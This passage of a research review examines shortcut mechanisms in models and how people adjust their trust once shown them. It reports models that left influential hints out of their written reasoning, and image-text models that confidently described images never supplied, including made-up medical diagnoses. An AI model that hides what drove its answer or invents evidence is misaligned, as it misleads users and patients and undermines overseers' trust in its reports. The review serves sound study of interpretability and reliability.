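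Lindsey and colleagues chose this example with a clear idea of what they would find, and they say their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try. Their analysis also doesn't explain why the model used the hint. But the test of changing the hint doesn't depend on the circuit analysis, and anyone can repeat it on another question.

*Reasoning for No Reason* describes experiments in which Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave other models hints that pointed to wrong answers. The hints influenced the models' answers, but the models often didn't mention them in their written reasoning. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) therefore recommends that people keep using written reasoning to communicate, but not treat it as a sufficient explanation of the answer without further checks, such as altering the model's internal states.

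### A profession classifier that relied on gender

If circuit analysis can identify a shortcut inside a model, researchers may be able to remove it. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, tried this on a classifier they trained to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted profession perfectly. They tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

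The classifier was right about the person's profession 61.9% of the time. It answered "nurse" for women and "professor" for men 87.4% of the time. These figures imply that it was right about roughly 99% of the male professors and female nurses, but only 25% of the female professors and male nurses.

The researchers used a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break the model's internal states into features, only a few of which are active at once. They found 67 features that contributed to the classifier's accuracy on its training data. To interpret each feature, they looked at the texts that activated it most strongly and at which words became more or less likely when they removed it. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession, including some that promoted words associated with women, and switched those 55 off.

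| Classifier | Right about profession | Answer matches gender | Right about profession in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| With 55 features switched off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Switched off, then trained further | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on all four groups from the start | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The further training used the same male professors and female nurses as before, but the classifier ended up about as accurate as one trained on all four groups. The language model's internal states must already have contained plenty of information about profession, so the original classifier's failures were not evidence that the model lacked it.

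Switching off the features also lowered accuracy on male professors and female nurses from about 99% to 92.5%, because gender had been good evidence for those people. Marks and colleagues accept that such signals can be predictive, but object to them because nobody intended the classifier to use them. Their objection is a good reason to remove gender from a program that assesses job applicants, but it doesn't show that the classifier's earlier answers were unreliable for people like those in its training set.

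The experiment used a very small language model, Pythia-70M, and only two professions. The autoencoders also did not capture 1% to 15% of the variation in the model's internal states, and that variation could contain other traces of gender. But the result on the balanced test is strong evidence that the researchers removed most of the shortcut, because that result doesn't depend on whether they interpreted each feature correctly.

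### Arithmetic by many partial rules

A surprising mechanism isn't always a shortcut of this kind. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examines how four language models answer problems such as 226 − 68 without writing out intermediate steps. It focuses on Llama3-8B, which processes each number up to 1,000 as a single unit rather than as separate digits.

They first used activation patching to find the circuit responsible. When they replaced the activity of everything outside it with average values, the circuit still accounted for 96% of the model's performance. About 200 neurons in each of the last 16 layers were enough to produce correct answers.

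Most of these neurons follow simple rules. One is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to properties such as whether the first number is even. The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to a rule, and they call the collection a "bag of heuristics".

Such rules can work together. In an invented example, one rule favours results between 150 and 180, another favours results that end in 8, and a third favours results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first two rules leave 158, 168 and 178 as candidates, and the third leaves only 158, which is the right answer even though none of the rules can subtract on its own.

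Nikankin and colleagues tested whether the model needed the rules by disabling all the neurons that followed one rule and giving the model problems to which that rule applied. Accuracy on these problems fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, a larger drop than on other problems. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, disabling 25 relevant neurons in each layer brought accuracy close to zero.

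The model's use of these rules counts against the claim that it uses the method taught in schools, but it doesn't discredit the model's correct answers. An explanation discredits an answer only if it implies that the model wasn't responding to the right thing. Here, the model gets 158 from 226 and 68 using rules that depend on the numbers in the problem, and different numbers would activate different rules and usually produce a different, correct answer. In the cosine example, by contrast, the answer came from the user's suggestion and would have been the same if the angle had been different.

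The word-overlap rule falls between these two cases. Its output depends on the sentences, but not on who did what to whom, which can determine whether the hypothesis follows. Each arithmetic rule also leaves out something important, but the other rules can compensate.

The arithmetic mechanism still partly fits the definition of a shortcut, because it fails on some problems that the school method would get right. The problems the model got wrong had more relevant neurons on average, but these gave slightly less total support to the right answer. The researchers had expected the model to have too few relevant rules for those problems. Knowing the mechanism therefore doesn't help much in spotting wrong answers. A user would learn more from the model's accuracy on problems of the same size and type.

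Nikankin and colleagues warn that models may work differently if they read numbers one digit at a time, and that researchers may notice only the rules that make sense to people. Lindsey and colleagues found something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where separate circuits work out the last digit of a sum and its approximate size.

### Answers about images that nobody supplied

Image-text models take a picture and a question and reply in words. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested what these models do when the picture is missing. They asked 200 questions, in 20 categories, about images they had not attached. Leading models, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described the missing images without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time on average. The researchers call these descriptions mirages. When they added a common instruction to rely on the visual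 evidence, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time.

The descriptions could be very specific. Gemini-3-Pro gave the number on a Texas licence plate. When asked about the same missing tissue slide, GPT-5 identified it as kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified it as heart muscle.

In another test, the researchers told Gemini-3-Pro that a medical image was attached when it wasn't and asked for a diagnosis, 200 times for each of five kinds of image. It diagnosed disease, including heart attacks and melanoma, far more often than it reported a normal result. If an upload failed, a patient could get an alarming diagnosis that wasn't based on any image. The models noticed missing images more often in ordinary chat interfaces than in the developer interface, but this difference disappeared when they were told there was an attachment.

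Many of the answers models give without images are correct. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six benchmarks, three of them medical, with and without the images. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%.

These percentages include lucky guesses. On MicroVQA, a set of five-option questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with images and about 44% without them, so it kept 71% of its accuracy. Guessing would have given 20%, so the model kept 57% of its margin over chance. The equivalent figures are 52% on MedXpertQA-MM, a set of expert medical questions, and 45% on MMMU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects.

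Asadi and colleagues also state that every model's score without images was larger than its gain from adding them. The counts they report from a later part of the study don't entirely support this. Gemini-3-Pro answered about 32% of the MicroVQA questions correctly without images and 68.8% with them, so its gain of about 37 percentage points was larger than its score without images.

### A text-only model that beat radiologists

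Researchers tested how much a model could learn from questions alone, using ReXVQA, a large benchmark about chest X-rays. They removed all the images and trained Qwen2.5, a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 of the questions. On test questions it had not seen, the model outperformed every leading image-text model and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the benchmark's own.

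The comparison was unfair to the radiologists, who had not studied 100,000 of the benchmark's questions. The model couldn't have found anything in an X-ray, so its success must have come from the wording of the questions and options, patterns in how the benchmark was built, and general medical knowledge such as which diseases are common.

A text-only model that does well on a medical benchmark presents a problem close to that of Clever Hans, the horse whose questioners unintentionally gave away the answers. People who write benchmark questions and their wrong alternatives know the right answers, and can leave traces of them in the same way. A doctor who asks about a new patient doesn't know the answer, so the question won't contain those traces. The model's answers are good evidence of what the benchmark's answer key contains, but they give no reason to expect the model to diagnose new patients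 well.

Some information in the question's text would still be useful in a clinic. If a question gives a patient's age and symptoms, a doctor can also make a reasonable guess before looking at the X-ray. But the doctor already has this information and wants the model to add something from the image.

To find questions that can be answered without the image, benchmark developers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues found that this method can miss many such questions. GPT-5.1 usually did worse when they told it to guess than when they left the image out without comment. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 subjects, better in 5 and the same in 2. They suggest that the model works differently when it behaves as if it had an image, but they did not examine its internal states. The instruction to guess might instead have made it answer less carefully.

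A stricter method, B-Clean, removes every question that any of the models under comparison can answer correctly without the image. With three models, it removed 74% to 77% of the questions in three benchmarks. GPT-5.1's score on MicroVQA then fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, which is below chance.

Much of this comes from the method. If three models guessed independently on five-option questions, at least one would answer correctly about 49% of the time, so B-Clean would remove nearly half of the questions even if their text contained no clues to the answer. It would also tend to keep questions whose wording points towards a wrong answer. The 15.4% score therefore does not measure how well GPT-5.1 understands images. Asadi and colleagues accept that the cleaned scores are useful only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

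### Correct answers when the image is present

None of this shows that models ignore images when they have them. Asadi and colleagues explicitly say they don't claim this, and Asadi told Live Science (*AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate their findings*) that the models are "very good at interpreting images". Their data support this, since Gemini-3-Pro's improvement on MicroVQA means that images changed its answers from wrong to right on more than a third of the questions.

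When a model gives the same correct answer with and without the image, it may have ignored the image, or it may have used the image to reach an answer that it would otherwise have got from the text. Removing the image can't distinguish between these possibilities. A better test is to replace the image with a similar one that changes the correct answer. A model that relies only on the text will give the same answer as before.

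Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell "mirage-like" from "non-mirage-like" answers using the internal activity of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL. They counted an answer given with the image as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and as non-mirage-like if, without the image, the model said it couldn't answer. They first reworded each question several times to find pairs of answers about the same image that fell into different groups.

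The best probes, which used the difference between matched examples, were 96% to 97% accurate on a set of radiology questions and 71% to 76% accurate on MedXpertQA. Probes that examined single answers were much less accurate, mostly between 57% and 75%. The model's internal activity therefore contains information about which group an answer belongs to. But the groups only approximate whether the model used the image, because it may have used the image even when it would have given the same answer without it.

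Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the text alone. In the other, it forms an internal representation of an image that isn't there and answers from that. If they are right, rewriting benchmark questions would help only with the first kind. They leave the causal test to future work.

Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, tried to stop mirages from reaching users. They tested 14 models on 19,004 examples and found mirage rates of 57.3% to 75.0%. They then used a separate image-text model to measure how well each image matched its question, and withheld the answer if the match was poor. This reduced the rate to 7.5%. Combining it with other detectors gave the best overall result, with a rate of 6.4%. The method can catch a blank or unrelated image, but it can't show whether the model used an image that matched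 the question.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that extra training lowered the mirage rates of ten models from 45–88% to 3–18%, though the models then sometimes refused to answer when the image was valid. They no longer described blank images. The remaining mirages occurred when the image was of the right kind but was not the one in question, such as another patient's X-ray. These cases are the best test of whether an answer depends on the image, because a model can learn to refuse a blank image without learning to read an X-ray.

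## How people change their trust when shown a shortcut

People who learn that a classifier relied on copyright tags should become much less confident that it can recognise horses. Their confidence in a particular "horse" answer should fall only as far as that answer's likelihood ratio falls, and the ratio may not change. Few experiments on how people react to explanations measure these two judgements separately, so working out whether people discount too little or too much takes some care.

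### Wolves, huskies and snow

In the best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced the attribution method LIME, trained a classifier on 20 pictures of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. The researchers had planted this flaw to test whether people would spot it.

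The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten pictures with the classifier's answers, eight of which were right. The classifier got a husky on snow and a wolf without snow wrong. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told huskies from wolves. They answered the same questions again after seeing LIME's explanations for the same pictures.

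| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The students were right to lose trust, because they were asked how well the classifier would work in the real world, where huskies often stand on snow. They were not asked how likely a particular answer was to be right. If the ten pictures showed five animals of each kind, four of the five "wolf" answers were correct, and the explanations were no reason to revise that figure for similar pictures.

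The experiment had no comparison group that saw explanations from a classifier that didn't use a shortcut, so some students might have lost trust after seeing any explanation. Being asked the same question twice may also have led students to think they should change their answer. Snow is an easy cue to spot, since 12 students suspected it before seeing any explanation.

Another of Ribeiro and colleagues' experiments is better evidence that explanations can help people tell a good model from a bad one. People recruited online, who knew a little about religion but were not experts in machine learning, compared two versions of the classifier that sorted messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The original classified 94.0% of held-out messages correctly, but only 57.3% of pages from religious and atheist websites. The second version, trained on data from which the researchers had removed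 many of the misleading words, scored 88.6% and 69.0% respectively. Participants who saw explanations from both were good at picking the second as the one that would do better in the real world, although it scored lower on the held-out messages. General suspicion of explained models can't account for this, because both models came with explanations.

### Clinicians and a model that detected age

Clinicians diagnosing patients did much worse. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. They saw two patients without a model's predictions, three with predictions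 from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. About half the clinicians also saw heatmaps.

| What the clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heatmaps | 77.4% | +4.4 |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heatmaps | 63.9% | −9.1 |

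The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. Clinicians normally know a patient's age, so they learned nothing new from this output. Their accuracy should have stayed near 73% if they had recognised the shortcut and ignored the predictions, but they clearly didn't discount them enough.

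The heatmaps recovered about 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost, a difference that could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a useful benefit is still possible. But the study is fairly convincing evidence that heatmaps don't enable clinicians to discard the bad advice altogether.

The problem was probably more that the clinicians didn't recognise the shortcut than that they weighed it incorrectly. A doctor can't tell from a highlighted collarbone that the model is estimating age. Jabbour said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it means. Ribeiro and colleagues' students, by contrast, had studied machine learning and were asked directly how the classifier worked.

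*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, a study of planted cues by Adebayo and colleagues (2022), concludes that explanations can reveal a model's reliance on a visible cue if the practitioner already knows about the cue. A hospital that has found a shortcut should therefore tell its doctors what the cue is and which outputs it affects, and not expect them to work this out from heatmaps.

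### When people don't mind an irrelevant cue

Even a general warning about shortcuts may not be enough to make people trust a model less when they see one. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, asked 59 people to rate a simulated AI that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger. Each decision was explained with five other pictures that supposedly activated the AI in a similar way. If all five had the same background as the original, this suggested that the AI was using the background, which had nothing to do with danger. An instruction video had explained that the pictures could be too similar, and that this cast doubt on whether the AI would recognise other scenes.

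Participants should have given lower ratings when the background stayed the same. Their average rating out of 100 was 55.0 when it stayed the same and 53.6 when it varied, which is no clear difference. Only five of the 59 preferred varied backgrounds by at least five points, while 14 preferred identical ones. When the explanations showed that the AI had ignored the person's distance from the tracks, participants sometimes gave it more credit for matching the background, which is close to rewarding a shortcut.

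Müller and Klausing suggest that participants may have ignored the background because they were answering the easier question of whether the features in the pictures were relevant to danger. The participants were novices judging an imaginary system, and railway safety experts might do better. But a background that repeats exactly is easier to notice than most real shortcuts.

Extra information can also make people trust a bad model more. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicted who would pass the American bar exam. It predicted failure for every Black man and success for everyone else, and it was 93.7% accurate because nearly everybody passed. Predicting success for everyone would have been 94.8% accurate, so most of the Black men the model predicted would fail must have passed.

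Participants judged eight candidates with the model's help. One group saw little beyond each candidate's profile and the prediction. Another also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw charts and similar candidates as well. The information was all correct, but none of it showed which features the model used. The third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others. In the first group, 12 of 28 people raised a problem with race or gender, and fewer did in the groups that saw more information. The groups were small, but the result is worrying because a conscientious developer might provide the same kind of extra material.

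### Do explanations help people pick out the wrong answers?

An explanation is most useful if it makes people follow good advice more and bad advice less. Experiments often find that explanations do only the first, or do both only slightly.

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people gave their own answer and then saw the AI's suggestion. They switched to the suggestion 48% of the time when it was right and 34% of the time when it was wrong, a ratio of about 1.4. In one group the two rates were 76.7% and 73.3%, so those participants barely distinguished right suggestions from wrong ones.

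*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, but found no sign that they helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice. Both findings can hold because, if advice is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more often will improve their decisions, even an explanation they haven't understood.

Heatmaps can also change how much people trust a model. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of experiments with heatmaps, describes one study in which people expected a model to be right when its heatmap fell on relevant parts of the picture. That expectation is unreliable, because a heatmap can fall on the right place even if the model didn't use what is there. In another study, some heatmaps made people agree with the model more, whether it was right or wrong. Heatmaps may also do little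 to improve clinicians' accuracy. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans, whose accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI's predictions. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement.

### What people think discredits a belief

Plunkett, Buchak and Lombrozo (2020), in *When and why people think beliefs are “debunked” by scientific explanations*, ran five online experiments on which explanations people think discredit human beliefs. In the first four, participants read about a man, Michael, who learns something about the origin of one of his beliefs, such as that there is a God or that germs cause some diseases. They then rated how this should change his confidence, from −3 to +3, where positive numbers meant that he should hold the belief more firmly.

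| Experiment | Participants | What Michael learns about the process behind his belief | Average change advised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 173 | It usually goes with true beliefs | +1.36 |
| | | It goes with beliefs on this subject | +0.83 |
| | | It usually goes with false beliefs | −0.40 |
| 2 | 107 | It is working normally | +0.75 |
| | | It is working abnormally | −0.06 |
| 3 | 258 | It is normal | +0.34 |
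| | | It is abnormal | −0.17 |
| 4 | 196 | It is doing what it evolved to do | +0.39 |
| | | It is defective | −0.45 |

Participants tended to treat a normally functioning process as support for the belief. An abnormal process removed this support, but clearly lowered confidence only in the fourth experiment (the −0.06 and −0.17 could be due to chance). In that experiment, whether the brain was working properly affected confidence, but whether the brain activity was common or rare made no detectable difference. The same pattern appeared in the third experiment, where the explanations cited genes, ways of reasoning or childhood attachment instead of brain activity.

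In the second experiment, participants advised more confidence in a belief after learning that this brain region worked normally. This was a mistake, because the story stated that activity in the region had no connection with whether a belief was true. In the first experiment, participants reacted rather weakly when the process usually accompanied false beliefs, even though this is evidence against the belief. For moral beliefs, they advised no loss of confidence at all.

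Prior opinion also affected the results. In the third experiment, participants said their own belief would grow stronger if Michael shared it and his belief had a normal explanation, or if he held the opposite belief and it had an abnormal one. In the fifth experiment, 539 people considered imaginary discoveries that explained atheism or belief in God. Atheists were more sceptical of a discovery that traced atheism to abnormal brain activity than of one that traced it to normal activity. Their responses to explanations of belief in God showed the reverse. Theists showed no clear difference.

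None of these findings concerned models. They would carry over only if people treated a model's output somewhat as they treat a person's belief, had some idea of what it means for a model to work properly, and relied on that idea even when they had better information, such as a test score from their own hospital.

If the findings do carry over, shortcuts will be harder to detect. A network that uses a copyright tag is working normally, because training rewards any feature that predicts the label, so a user who is told this might be wrongly reassured. A doctor who already agreed with a diagnosis might also be too quick to dismiss evidence that the model had based it on a scanner marking. Both are guesses, but they could be tested.

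### How far distrust spreads

People also learn about a model from its mistakes, but they mostly adjust too little. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use a simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about pictures. As participants saw the results, their estimates of its accuracy moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required.

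In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and get one, three or five wrong. They then bid for the chance to use it themselves and win 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, a difference of six cents between one error and five. Someone who expected the tool to keep the same success rate would value that chance at 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five, a difference of 20 cents. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, but even if they expected only half of their instructions to be good enough, the difference should have been about 10 cents.

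Anthis and colleagues expected errors on simple diagrams to reduce people's trust more than errors on complex ones. The average bids were 23 and 25 cents respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. Failure on an easy case can mean that a model isn't doing the task as intended, but these participants don't seem to have drawn that conclusion.

People can't adjust to errors they never find out about. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who received no feedback on the true answers were persuaded as much by an AI that had been wrong in every earlier round as by one that had always been right. With feedback, they learned which one to rely on. Most shortcuts also go unnoticed because the outputs they produce look like any others until somebody checks them.

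People can also distrust too much. Biswas and colleagues describe earlier research on "algorithm aversion", in which a few visible errors lowered trust more than Bayes' rule would, so people relied less even on superior algorithms. In their own experiment, distrust also carried over between tasks. When someone's estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points lower at the end of one task, their starting estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points lower. The researchers hold that rational users would start afresh with each task. This seems too strict. The AI was the same, and a system that is bad at one task may well be bad at another, so some carry-over is sensible until the user has seen results from the new task.

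Distrust that spreads to unrelated systems is harder to defend. Biswas and colleagues describe a study by Richardson and colleagues in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated ones. In another study, by Manoli and colleagues, people who saw one AI behave harmfully extended their distrust to AI systems in general, more strongly than they extended distrust from one human to others. But distrust doesn't always spread. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), an AI-supported expert's failure lowered people's trust in the expert but had no detectable effect on their trust in the AI.

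How far distrust should spread from one system to another after a shortcut is found depends on what the systems share. If two X-ray models learned from the same images, a shortcut in one is a good reason to check the other, but little reason to doubt a grammar checker. Within a single model, people should mainly distrust the outputs that the shortcut could have influenced. None of these experiments tested whether people make that distinction. A simple test would tell people that the horse classifier relies on tags, show them how often it had been right on tagged and untagged images in their archive, and then have them bet on its answers for new images of each kind. If they bet less on both kinds whatever the record showed, they would be discarding good evidence because of the shortcut.

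A little too much distrust may do less harm than these comparisons suggest, if it leads people to check. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking with an AI, people who trusted the AI less used the underlying evidence more. This is only a correlation, and people who like to check things may be less trusting to begin with. But one participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".
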